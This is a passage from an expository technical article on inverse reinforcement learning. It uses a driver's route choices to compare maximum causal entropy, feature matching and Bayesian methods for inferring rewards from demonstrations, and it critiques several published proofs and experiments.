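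Suppose the forecast is ¼, ¼ and ½. The loss is 1.39 when she takes route 1 or 2 and 0.69 when she takes route 3. She takes route 3 half the time, so the average loss is 1.04 however she divides her other trips between routes 1 and 2. With a forecast of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the average loss is 0.80 if all her other trips are on route 1, but 1.50 if they are all on route 2. A forecaster who wants the smallest average loss in the worst case should therefore choose the even split.

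In Grünwald and Dawid's proof of the general case, a maximum entropy distribution subject to fixed feature averages has the form exp(α₀ + α·t(x)), where t(x) is the list of features. Its log loss is a constant plus a weighted sum of features, so the average loss depends only on the feature averages, which Nature cannot change. A forecaster who uses this distribution therefore loses the same amount on average against every permitted behaviour, and that amount is the maximum entropy. Any other forecast does worse if Nature picks the maximum entropy distribution, because the best forecast against a known distribution is that distribution. The maximum entropy forecast therefore has the best worst case.

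In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues extended this result to sequences of actions in which the agent learns the state only as it goes along. The soft Bellman equations show why it carries over. When γ is 1 and all trips begin in the same state s₀, the average log loss of the fitted policy is

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s_0) - \theta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the expectation is the same for every policy with the demonstrator's averages. For the driver this is 1.39 − 0.69 × ½, or 1.04 again. The forecaster must know the transition probabilities and use only what the agent has seen so far. Ziebart and colleagues point out that there is no such guarantee for methods that maximise another entropy, such as that of the whole path, and then average over future states. Chen and Ziebart, in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*,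 prove a matching result for the reverse problem, where the policy is known and the environment is not.

This is a good reason to use the method for forecasting, but a limited one. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether to maximise entropy, and they warn that preparing for the worst case has problems. The result also depends on the loss. If the forecaster only has to name one route and loses 1 for a wrong guess, guessing Route 3 is wrong half the time however the driver divides her other trips. Under this loss, there is no reason to favour an even split of those trips.

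More importantly for reward ambiguity, the game does not include a reward. Nature may choose behaviour that reflects no preference. For example, a neighbour who shares the driver's car might decide that they will take route 3 on odd-numbered days. The guarantee still holds, and the learner still infers that the driver prefers route 3 by 0.69.

### What a multiplier measures

The weight θ is the rate at which the highest attainable entropy falls as the required average rises. If the driver had to take route 3 on 51 per cent of trips instead of 50, the highest attainable entropy would fall by about 0.007, which is 0.01 times the weight of 0.69. This definition does not depend on what the driver wants. Ziebart and colleagues likewise advise readers to interpret utilities as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions".

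We can treat θ as a measure of what she wants only if we also assume that she follows the soft-value Boltzmann model, which connects her choices to her reward. Maximising entropy leads to the same formula, but it gives us no reason to believe that the model describes her.

Even with that assumption, the multipliers are not unique if the features always add up to 1, as they do when the learner has one feature for each route. The model then fits whenever routes 1 and 2 have equal weights and the weight on route 3 is 0.69 higher.

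The program still has to return three numbers, and other parts of the procedure determine which ones. Each step's changes to the weights sum to zero, so the total of the weights stays constant. A search that starts at (0, 0, 0) ends at (−0.23, −0.23, 0.46), and one that starts at (1, 1, 1) ends at (0.77, 0.77, 1.46). A very small penalty on the absolute values of the weights would lead to (0, 0, 0.69) instead.

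On the present map, it does not matter which set of weights the learner chooses. But suppose the driver could also stay at home, and the learner assigns staying at home a reward of 0. The soft-value model then predicts that she stays at home 24 per cent of the time with the first set of weights, 10 per cent with the second and 20 per cent with the third. Neither the 20 trips nor the entropy favours any of these predictions.

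*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* starts from a policy that maximises reward plus entropy and still finds a different reward function for every possible assignment of soft values to states.

### How the features do the selecting

With one feature per route, the feature averages also determine the policy, since only one policy takes the routes with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. Maximizing entropy therefore doesn't affect which policy is selected.

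The same is true in larger problems if the learner has an indicator for every combination of state, action and time step. The averages then record how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, and dividing by how often she was in that state gives her policy in every state she visited. *A Novel Variational Lower Bound for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a related result by Ho and Ermon (2016), that inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of a problem in which the learner matches these frequencies, and the rewards are the multipliers on the matching constraints.

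Having so many features makes the policy certain but leaves the reward very uncertain. If the learner in the driver example has separate features for the shared road and for each of the three routes, it can add 5 to the weight on the shared road and subtract 5 from the weights on routes 1 and 2 without changing the policy, as in the earlier example of potential shaping. Both rewards give the same entropy, so maximizing entropy does not favour either one.

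Entropy matters more when the learner has few features, but then a great deal depends on which features the designer picked. The same 20 trips can lead to quite different conclusions if the three routes are equally long:

| The learner's only feature | Fitted probabilities of routes 1, 2 and 3 | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | None between the routes |
| Took route 3 | ¼, ¼, ½ | Likes route 3, by 0.69 |
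| Took route 1 | ¼, ⅜, ⅜ | Dislikes route 1, by 0.41 |

Each of the three policies is the most random one that matches the measured average. The learner in the last row predicts that she will take route 3 on 37.5 per cent of trips, although she took it on half, because the designer did not set it up to count those trips.

Adding features does not always help. Chen and Ziebart warn that too many constraints lead to overfitting when data are limited, while constraints that are too loose lead to poor predictions. They recommend matching the most salient properties, which requires someone to judge which properties those are.

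Ziebart and colleagues described each Pittsburgh taxi route by 22 counts: the miles on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. They assumed that drivers were balancing time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other costs. If a driver avoids a street because it is stressful, that choice can affect the weights only through these counts. A high cost for left turns might therefore mean that drivers dislike turning left, or something often found where people turn left.

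### Equal performance without the right reward

Matching features does come with a promise about reward, though it is a promise about how much the agent earns. The guarantee that Abbeel and Ng give for rewards that are weighted sums of the features, w*·φ, also covers near matches. Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Write μ(π) for the feature expectations of the learner's policy and μ_E for those of the demonstrator. If the distance between these two lists is at most ε, then

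$$\big|\,w^{*}\!\cdot\mu(\pi) - w^{*}\!\cdot\mu_E\,\big| \;\le\; \lVert w^{*}\rVert_2\,\lVert \mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the difference between what the learner's policy and the demonstrator earn under the true reward. The inequality holds for any policy that comes this close to the averages, however random or predictable, so it does not depend on maximum entropy.

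Requiring the true reward to be linear in the features is demanding. Abbeel and Ng note that the true reward in driving may be "personal happiness", which is hard to compute from the state of the road. They show that if the features leave out part of the reward, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest amount left out in any state, a bound that is reassuring only if that amount is small.

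Another driver, for example, has a tall van. She takes route 1 half the time and route 3 half the time, but never route 2, because it has a low bridge. If the only feature is "took route 3", the maximum entropy policy is again ¼, ¼ and ½. This policy matches her average exactly and keeps the worst-case guarantee on log loss, but it hits the bridge on one trip in four. If each collision reduces the reward by 100, the policy loses an average of 25 per trip to collisions that she avoids.

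Ziebart and colleagues tested performance in a case where the condition was true, using a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They added noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering under a known cost function, producing five imperfect demonstrations of 100 time steps each. They learned one cost function from these demonstrations with their own method and another with maximum margin planning, which searches for costs that make the demonstrated behaviour better than every alternative by a clear margin. They then computed the optimal controller for each learned cost function and measured how well it performed under the original one.

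Maximum margin planning did poorly because it searches for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, and none existed for these noisy demonstrations. The maximum causal entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

The matching guarantee alone would not explain that success, because it applies to the fitted random policy and not to the optimal controller for the learned costs. The controller did well because the costs were quadratic, made up of squares and products of the helicopter's state and control variables. With such costs, the fitted policy is the optimal controller plus random noise. Whatever the true weights are, this policy has the same average cost as the demonstrations, and removing the noise can only reduce that cost. The experiment supports the method as a way to build a good controller from imperfect examples. The researchers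 did not measure how close the learned weights were to the original ones, and the controller could do well even if they were far apart.

### When a good copy is enough

Defenders of feature matching can reply that recovering the reward is unnecessary. In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm picks weights under which the demonstrator does better than every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the learner's attempts. The classifier is no longer needed once the learner can match the demonstrator.

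The right probabilities are also enough for prediction, whether the model's weights describe a driver's preferences or just her habits. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to warn drivers about traffic on roads they were likely to take and to help hybrid cars manage their batteries. On 7,403 taxi trips kept for testing, their model's most likely route covered 78.8 per cent of the actual route on average, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always chose the fastest route.

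This reply is convincing as long as the agent does the same task in the same environment and the designer has included the features that matter. However, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner matched the demonstrator. If a road closes, for example, the old feature averages may be impossible to reach, and the agent has to rely on the weights.

It also has to rely on them if it is to do better than the demonstrator. An agent that maximises the driver's inferred reward takes route 3 every time. Its average for that feature is then 1 instead of ½, so it is no longer guaranteed to earn what she earns, and the argument from quadratic costs does not apply to a choice between roads. Whether she would be happy with the result depends on whether she really prefers route 3, and her trips alone do not establish that.

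## How does Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning build a posterior over rewards?

If the driver's trips are not enough to tell whether she prefers route 3, a learner can assign a probability to each possible answer instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

The learner begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each reward function before any behaviour comes in. It then computes the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions if a given reward function is the true one. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

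$$P(R\mid \mathcal D)=\frac{P(\mathcal D\mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'}P(\mathcal D\mid R')\,P(R')}.$$

A reward function gains probability if it makes the observed actions more likely than the other reward functions do on average. This average is a weighted sum over reward functions, or an integral if rewards can take any value.

### The likelihood of an action

The learner needs a behavioural model to compute the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir use the optimal-value Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is exp(βQ*)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities in each state add up to one. They describe β as the learner's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose good actions.

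They also assume that the demonstrator is trying to earn reward, not exploring, and that her policy never changes. Each choice then depends only on the state and the reward, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of the individual action probabilities. The probability of a trajectory also includes the transition probabilities, but Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) point out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* that these do not vary with the reward, so the learner can leave them out.

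The learner can use a few observed actions without knowing the whole policy, and the method allows for mistakes by the demonstrator. The reward of a state she never visited still affects the likelihood, through the Q* of actions that lead there. For example, the driver passed the turning to the village five times. With β = 1, five passes would be about 1,300 times less likely if the village were worth 2 more to her than driving on than if she were indifferent. But they would be less than twice as likely if the village were worth 5 less than driving on as they would be if it were worth 2 less, so the posterior between those two values depends mostly on the prior.

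### Two posteriors from the same 20 trips

Let d be the advantage of route 3 over routes 1 and 2, which are worth the same. Suppose d can be −1, 0 or +1, each with a prior probability of ⅓, and β is 1. At the second fork, the driver is equally likely to take either route whatever d is, so those ten choices do not affect the posterior. At the first fork, Q* is d for route 3 and 0 for the shared road, so she takes route 3 with probability p = e^d/(e^d + 1). She took it on ten of 20 trips, so the likelihood is proportional to p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰.

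If d is 0, then p is ½ and p(1 − p) is 0.25. If d is +1 or −1, p(1 − p) is 0.197. Raising both values to the tenth power gives the likelihoods of the trips, which are 0.09 times as likely under either preference as under no preference. Dividing by the total, 1 + 0.09 + 0.09, gives a posterior of 0.85 for no preference and 0.08 for each preference.

A Bayesian learner can use the soft-value model instead, with p = e^d/(e^d + 2). The preference that best fits an even split at the first fork is then d = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, closer to +1 than to 0.

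| d | Chance of route 3, optimal-value model | Posterior | Chance of route 3, soft-value model | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

From the same trips, prior and β, one learner infers that the driver probably has no preference, and the other that she probably prefers route 3. They still disagree when d can take any value instead of only three. With a flat prior over all values of d, the first learner assigns a 50 per cent probability to her preferring route 3, and the second assigns about 94 per cent.

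Both learners become more confident with more trips, if the split stays the same. After 40 trips, the optimal-value posterior for no preference is 0.98, and the soft-value posterior for +1 is 0.87.

Both calculations treat the 20 trips as 20 separate choices at the first fork. If the driver decides her first turn only once every two days, she has made only ten choices. The optimal-value posterior probability of no preference should then be 0.62, not 0.85.

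### What each prior assumes

When they have no other information, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which they apply here to a distribution over rewards.

For a learner who knows only the range of the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between −R_max and R_max. A learner who does not want to name a limit can give every set of rewards equal weight, but the total weight is then infinite. It stays infinite after any number of observations, because in their setting adding a constant to every state's reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. There is therefore no valid posterior.

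"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" recommends a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero when most states have negligible rewards. For planning tasks, in which most states are worth little and a few goals are worth a lot, it suggests a Beta prior that concentrates probability near the two ends of the reward range. However, the paper's Beta prior is symmetrical, so it makes rewards near the top of the range as likely as rewards near the bottom. Unequal parameters would better represent a task with only a few goals.

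Their last prior drops independence. It comes from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up:

$$P(R)\propto\exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')}R(s)R(s')-H\sum_s R(s)\Big).$$

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, and J sets how strongly their rewards depend on each other. With the signs as printed, J has to be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards. H shifts all the rewards up or down.

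The choice of prior matters most where behaviour is uninformative. Suppose route 3 consists of two stretches of road, and the learner knows that together they are worth 2. The driver always takes both or neither, so her trips cannot show how the 2 is divided. Only the prior separates an even division, 1 and 1, from an uneven one, 1.9 and 0.1:

| Prior | Assumption | Odds of the even division against the uneven one |
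|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any value in the range is as likely as any other | 1 to 1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Most rewards are small and large ones are very rare | 2.2 to 1 |
| Laplace | Most rewards are small but a few may be large | 1 to 1 |
| Beta, from 0 to 2 | Rewards lie near the bottom or top of the range | 1 to 5.3 |
| Ising, J = −1 | Neighbouring stretches have similar rewards | 2.2 to 1 |

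The posterior odds are the same as the prior odds, however often she drives.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon. Each state records facts such as whether the agent has a key, and neighbouring states differ in one of them. Many of these facts do not affect the reward. For example, whether the door is locked does not matter once the agent has the treasure. The learner recovered the rewards more accurately with the Ising prior than with a uniform or Gaussian one. This is good evidence for using background knowledge when it is correct, as it was in these games.

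A prior can also cover rewards that depend on history. Topper and colleagues consider an agent delivering coffee, which earns a reward for reaching the office only if it has the coffee. They represent such a reward as a small machine that changes its internal state as events happen and outputs reward accordingly. Their prior favours simple machines by giving each transition a 3/4 chance of giving no reward and a 3/5 chance of leaving the machine's state unchanged.

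### Older tie-breaks as priors

The log-posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, apart from a constant. Reporting only the most probable reward therefore means maximising a measure of fit plus a measure of the reward's prior plausibility. Ng and Russell's objective, a margin minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, has a similar form.

Ramachandran and Amir state without proof a theorem that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. The prior explains the algorithm's penalty on reward size, since the logarithm of a Laplace density is a constant minus a multiple of |R|.

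The margin is harder to explain because the Boltzmann log-likelihood levels off as the margin grows, while Ng and Russell's objective rises at a constant rate. With two actions and a margin m between them, the log-likelihood of the better action is −ln(1 + e^(−βm)). At β = 1, this rises by 0.38 as m grows from 0 to 1, but by only 0.004 as m grows from 5 to 6. Maximizing the two can therefore select different rewards, so the equivalence seems approximate at best.

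*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended the idea to several other methods. It replaced the log-likelihood with β times a general score f, which measures how well a reward fits the demonstrations. For Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories, f is the value of the demonstrations minus the best value any policy could achieve, and the prior is uniform. Maximum margin planning, without one of its terms, uses a similar score with a Gaussian prior. For the 2008 maximum entropy method, f is the log-probability of the demonstrated paths, and the prior is again uniform. A uniform prior adds nothing to the score, so this case is the same as the earlier result that maximum entropy gives the maximum likelihood estimate.

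This makes the older methods' assumptions easier to see, but it doesn't fix the methods. With a uniform prior and the score for Ng and Russell's method, the all-zero reward still ties with any reward that makes the demonstrations optimal. Also, exp(βf) is called a likelihood, but it need not be the probability of the demonstrations under any model of how the demonstrator behaves.

Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward to the posterior average. In their example, the learner has seen the optimal action in each of five states arranged in a row. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the average reward made a different action optimal in the first state, while the most probable reward gave the right policy in every state. Ramachandran and Amir had argued for the average, partly because when a posterior has several peaks, no single peak represents it well.

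In an experiment from the same paper, the choice of prior greatly affected the accuracy of the recovered reward weights but had little effect on the value of the policies. Choi and Kim drew the rewards of 36 regions on a 24-by-24 grid from a Gaussian distribution and gave each learner ten trajectories of 50 steps. With a uniform prior, the most probable weights were 4.45 away from the true ones on average. With the Gaussian prior that had generated the rewards, the distance fell to 0.83. The policies lost 0.13 in value with the uniform prior and 0.16 with the Gaussian prior.

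Much of that improvement in distance may have come from shrinking the weights towards zero, because the true weights were small and a prior centred on zero also makes the estimates small. Being close to the true weights also did not ensure good policies. Maximum margin planning came almost as close, at 0.85, yet its policies lost 10.74.

### The missing normaliser

Ramachandran and Amir write the posterior as

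$$P(R\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{1}{Z'}\,\exp\Big(\beta\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\Big)\,P(R).$$

Z' depends on the reward because it contains the Z of every observed action, and each Z is a sum of terms like exp(βQ*), where Q* depends on the reward. Z' therefore does not generally cancel in the ratio of the posterior at two reward functions. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" says that the difficulty of computing Z' is not a problem because its algorithm needs only this ratio, but that reasoning requires Z' to be constant.

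Without these terms, a learner can improve the fit just by raising every reward. Adding c to the reward of every state adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q*. With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and 20 observed actions, raising every reward by 0.1 multiplies the supposed likelihood by e²⁰, or about 485 million, although the demonstrator's choice probabilities have not changed. Under a uniform prior, the most probable reward would be R_max in every state, whatever the demonstrator did.

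The driver's case shows the same error in a different form. If we set routes 1 and 2 to 0 and route 3 to d, each trip on route 3 adds d and the other choices add nothing, so the exponent is 10d and the formula gives d = +1 a probability above 0.999. We can describe the same preferences by setting route 3 to 0 and the other routes to −d. The ten trips on the shared road then each involve two choices worth −d, so the exponent is −20d and d = −1 gets nearly all the probability. With the normaliser in place, both descriptions give the posterior of 0.08, 0.85 and 0.08.

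The error may have been only in the written paper, not in the program. Ramachandran and Amir report that for a problem with 16 states, the rewards their program sampled closely matched the distribution of rewards that would have produced the same trajectory. An unnormalised posterior would have favoured high rewards everywhere, so the program may have computed the right ratios.

Later papers mostly write the likelihood correctly. Choi and Kim divide by the sum over the actions available in each state:

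$$P(\mathcal D\mid R)=\prod_i\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s_i,a;R)\big)}.$$

Topper and colleagues group this denominator with the terms that vary with the reward. But *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard likelihood as proportional to exp(βQ*). That is correct when comparing actions under one reward function but not when comparing reward functions, because the denominator changes with the reward.

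### Sampling from the posterior

The learner can check each reward function when there are three candidates. But even if each square on an eight-by-eight grid could have only three possible reward values, there would be 3⁶⁴ reward functions, or about 3 × 10³⁰. The learner would have to solve a planning problem to find Q* for each one.

The usual way round this is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through the possible rewards and visit each in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, restricts the rewards to evenly spaced values and repeats these steps:

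1. Propose a new reward function next to the current one.
2. Compute the value of each action under the current policy with the new rewards, and find a new optimal policy if some action now does better.
3. Move to the new reward function if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old.

In the driver's optimal-value posterior, the chain always accepts a proposed move from +1 to 0 but accepts a move from 0 to +1 only 9 per cent of the time. In the long run it spends 85 per cent of its time at 0. The second step saves computation because a small change in the rewards often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and for a fixed policy the Q-values are linear in the rewards.

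A chain like this can take a long time to cover the posterior, but Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk gets within ε of it in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states. The result holds for a uniform prior when R_max shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

That second condition is more restrictive than it looks. The bound on the number of steps contains a factor of e^(2b), where

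$$b=\frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

and the proof takes the number of observed actions to be N as well. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/N, b is 20 and the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. That number does not grow with N, so the theorem still holds, but nobody could run so many steps. With R_max = 0.05/N, the factor is only 7.4. In that case, however, the bounds in the proof let the logarithm of the posterior vary by at most 1, so the data could never make one reward function more than 2.7 times as probable as another.

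Ramachandran and Amir say the condition is "not really a restriction", because one can rescale the rewards afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards without raising β means assuming the demonstrator acts almost at random. The theorem therefore guarantees quick answers mainly where the demonstrations carry little information. The proof also omits the normaliser, but this is a smaller problem here because, under the same limits, the correct log-likelihood also varies by at most a constant.

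Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Some demonstrators had not finished learning, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk recovered rewards and policies much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

The choice of β also affects the search. Topper and colleagues explain that if β is too low, rewards that fit the demonstrations badly can look more plausible than the true one. If it is too high, even similar rewards have very different likelihoods and the search gets stuck. They wanted only the most probable reward, so they set β to 50 and raised the likelihood to the power 1/T, lowering T from at least 100,000 to between 50 and 300. At T = 200, 200 observed actions count as much as one would at T = 1. The search found rewards that let an agent match or beat its noisy demonstrators on three small grids, but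 the scores it compared were no longer posterior probabilities.

### Working backwards from values

Most of PolicyWalk's time goes on finding Q* for each proposed reward. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by proposing Q-values and deducing the reward from them:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

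If a proposal gives the shared road a value of 0.5, and routes 1 and 2 values of 0.3 and 0.2 from the second fork, then the reward for driving the shared road itself is 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2. The learner uses the Q-values to compute the likelihood and the deduced rewards to compute the prior. Because equal steps in Q-values do not correspond to equal steps in reward, the exact method includes a correction factor, but omitting it made little difference in practice.

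This method, ValueWalk, also uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant rewards that still have a good chance of acceptance. Successive samples from a chain resemble each other, so Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample, meaning the time it takes to gain as much information as one independent draw would give. They also gave PolicyWalk the same improved proposals, to separate the two changes:

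| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with improved proposals | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 seconds | 0.80 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| 36 | 9.00 seconds | 4.18 seconds | 0.71 seconds |
| 144 | 246.43 seconds | 18.44 seconds | 0.77 seconds |

At these rates, a thousand effective samples for 144 states would take PolicyWalk nearly three days and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. On the nine-state grid, the two sets of samples did not differ significantly in statistical tests, so ValueWalk's extra speed did not seem to reduce accuracy.

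ValueWalk can also handle continuous states by using a function that estimates Q-values from a description of the state. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours to train. AVRIL, a method Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, took one to five minutes. Both came close to the demonstrator's performance with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer to reach that level.

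### Approximating the posterior

AVRIL is fast because it uses variational inference. It adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to match the posterior as closely as possible, instead of drawing samples. AVRIL learns a distribution over the reward of each state but only a single estimate of the Q-values. Because it ties the rewards to that one estimate, it leaves out much of the uncertainty.

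Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead fit a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values themselves, including the correlations between them. These correlations are important because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state does not change the demonstrator's choices. The learner may know the difference between two roads well and have little idea what either is worth. Their method, QVIRL, minimises

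$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\ln p(a\mid s)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big).$$

The first term measures how badly the fitted distribution over rewards, q(R), predicts the demonstrations. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q(R) differs from the prior, p(R).

The formula for the reward contains a maximum, and the maximum of Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. QVIRL therefore replaces this maximum with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. Suppose the values of routes 1 and 2 are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of the better route then has a mean of 0.56, because at least one of the two is likely to turn out well. A cruder version uses the value of whichever route has the higher mean, which here gives a mean of 0. It would undervalue the fork and so overstate the reward for driving to it.

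Bajgar and colleagues checked QVIRL against 5,000 ValueWalk samples on each of 100 random eight-by-eight grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for ValueWalk and 52 per cent for AVRIL. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies based on the average reward scored 71 with QVIRL, 75 with ValueWalk and −22 with AVRIL.

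In these tests the demonstrator followed the assumed Boltzmann rule, and the learner knew the correct β and the Gaussian distribution that generated the rewards. An exact posterior would be well calibrated under those conditions, so the results show that QVIRL approximates the posterior well. They do not measure how often its intervals would contain a real person's reward.

Mandyam's group replace the behavioural model itself. Their method, KD-BIRL, needs records from earlier demonstrators whose reward functions the learner already knows. To judge whether a new driver has reward R, it gives the most weight to past drivers with rewards close to R and checks how often they acted as she did:

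$$\hat p(s,a\mid R)=\frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}.$$

K and K' are kernels, functions whose values fall as their two inputs become less alike. The learner never has to compute Q*, and it learns how demonstrators make mistakes from the records instead of assuming a Boltzmann rule. But the method requires knowing what the earlier demonstrators wanted. Mandyam and colleagues suggest that doctors' notes could supply the goals of past treatments.

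KD-BIRL's posterior provably concentrates on the rewards that fit the true behaviour as both sets of records grow, provided the earlier rewards cover the possible range well enough. Coverage was thin in the first experiment, which used a grid of four squares and only two earlier reward functions. With 25 squares, the average inferred reward still led to the right corner but was wrong in some other squares. Kernel methods work poorly with many unknowns, so the researchers reduced the reward to two weights for a grid of 100 squares. For a simulator of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 observed actions from the new task, KD-BIRL's rewards led to policies at least as good as AVRIL's. The experiments took about 150 hours of computing in total.

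### Current limits

Bayesian methods can now handle much larger problems than PolicyWalk could, but researchers can check the posterior only on small ones. The exact comparison for QVIRL covers problems with up to 64 states. On larger problems, Bajgar and colleagues judge QVIRL by its policies' performance and its predictions of held-out actions. Training it on the spacecraft task and a motorway simulator took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core.

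QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw screen images, which reportedly no earlier Bayesian method had done. With 20 demonstrations per game, training on a graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders. QVIRL scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a leading method that gives no posterior. So QVIRL provided uncertainty estimates with only slightly lower scores on these games, though nobody has an exact posterior to check those estimates against.

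Larger problems also require the designer to make more choices. For the Atari games, the prior assumes that similar-looking screens have similar rewards, and the researchers set by hand how much local shapes, motion and overall layout count. In continuous problems, the learner can compare the posterior with the prior only at sampled states, so a tuning weight replaces the balance between data and prior that Bayes' theorem would set. A larger weight keeps the rewards closer to the prior, so the width of the posterior depends partly on the weight the designer picks.

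## What can a posterior over rewards do that a single reward cannot?

An agent that only has to choose a policy may not need the full posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the agent minimizes its expected loss by following the best policy for the posterior mean of the reward function. This mean is itself a single reward function, so the agent could plan with it and discard the rest of the posterior.

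The proof takes a few lines. The loss of a policy π is the value of the best policy for the true reward minus the value of π. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, because V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The expected loss over the posterior is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(R)-V^\pi(R)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(R)\big]-(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[R].$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is the value of π under the average reward, which the optimal policy for that reward maximizes in every state.

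In the driver's case, d, the advantage of route 3, averages 0.72 under the soft-value posterior and 0 under the optimal-value posterior. An agent that uses the soft-value posterior therefore takes route 3 every time, while one that uses the optimal-value posterior may take any route.

Ramachandran and Amir claim slightly more than they prove. They state their result for any p-norm that combines the losses from different starting states into one number, but prove it only for the sum. Suppose reward functions A and B are equally likely. From one starting state, the agent's best action loses 1 under A and nothing under B. From another, going left loses 1 under B and going right loses 1.1 under A. Going left has the lower expected loss, 0.5 against 0.55, so the average reward favours it. But if the agent goes left, its largest loss across the two states is 1 under either reward. If it goes right,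 its largest loss is 1.1 under A and zero under B, or 0.55 on average. An agent that wants to minimise its expected largest loss should therefore go right, but it cannot work that out from the average reward.

### When the average contradicts the demonstrations

Choi and Kim object that the average reward can lead to a policy that contradicts the demonstrations. Their example is a row of five states with two actions. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the demonstrator always tries to move right. With a uniform prior, an agent that optimizes the average reward instead chooses the return action in the first two states. Choi and Kim attribute this to the infinitely many reward functions that do not fit the demonstrations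 but still count towards the average.

A reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal exactly when it satisfies Ng and Russell's linear inequalities, and an average of such rewards satisfies them too. The demonstrated policy can therefore be suboptimal under the posterior's average reward only if the posterior gives some probability to rewards under which the demonstrator chose badly. The Boltzmann model does this whenever β is finite and the prior includes such rewards.

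Whether it is a fault depends on whether the demonstrator makes mistakes. If she does, a good learner should sometimes overrule her. By the theorem, optimizing the average reward does this with the lowest expected loss, provided that the prior and the behavioural model are right. In Choi and Kim's example, the demonstrator made no mistakes, but the learner's model allowed for them.

Their other prior in this example was also less accurate than it looks. It peaks at the true rewards, but Choi and Kim restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, and within that range its mean is about 0.47 for the first state and 0.54 for the last. These mean rewards favour staying in the first state before the learner has seen any behaviour.

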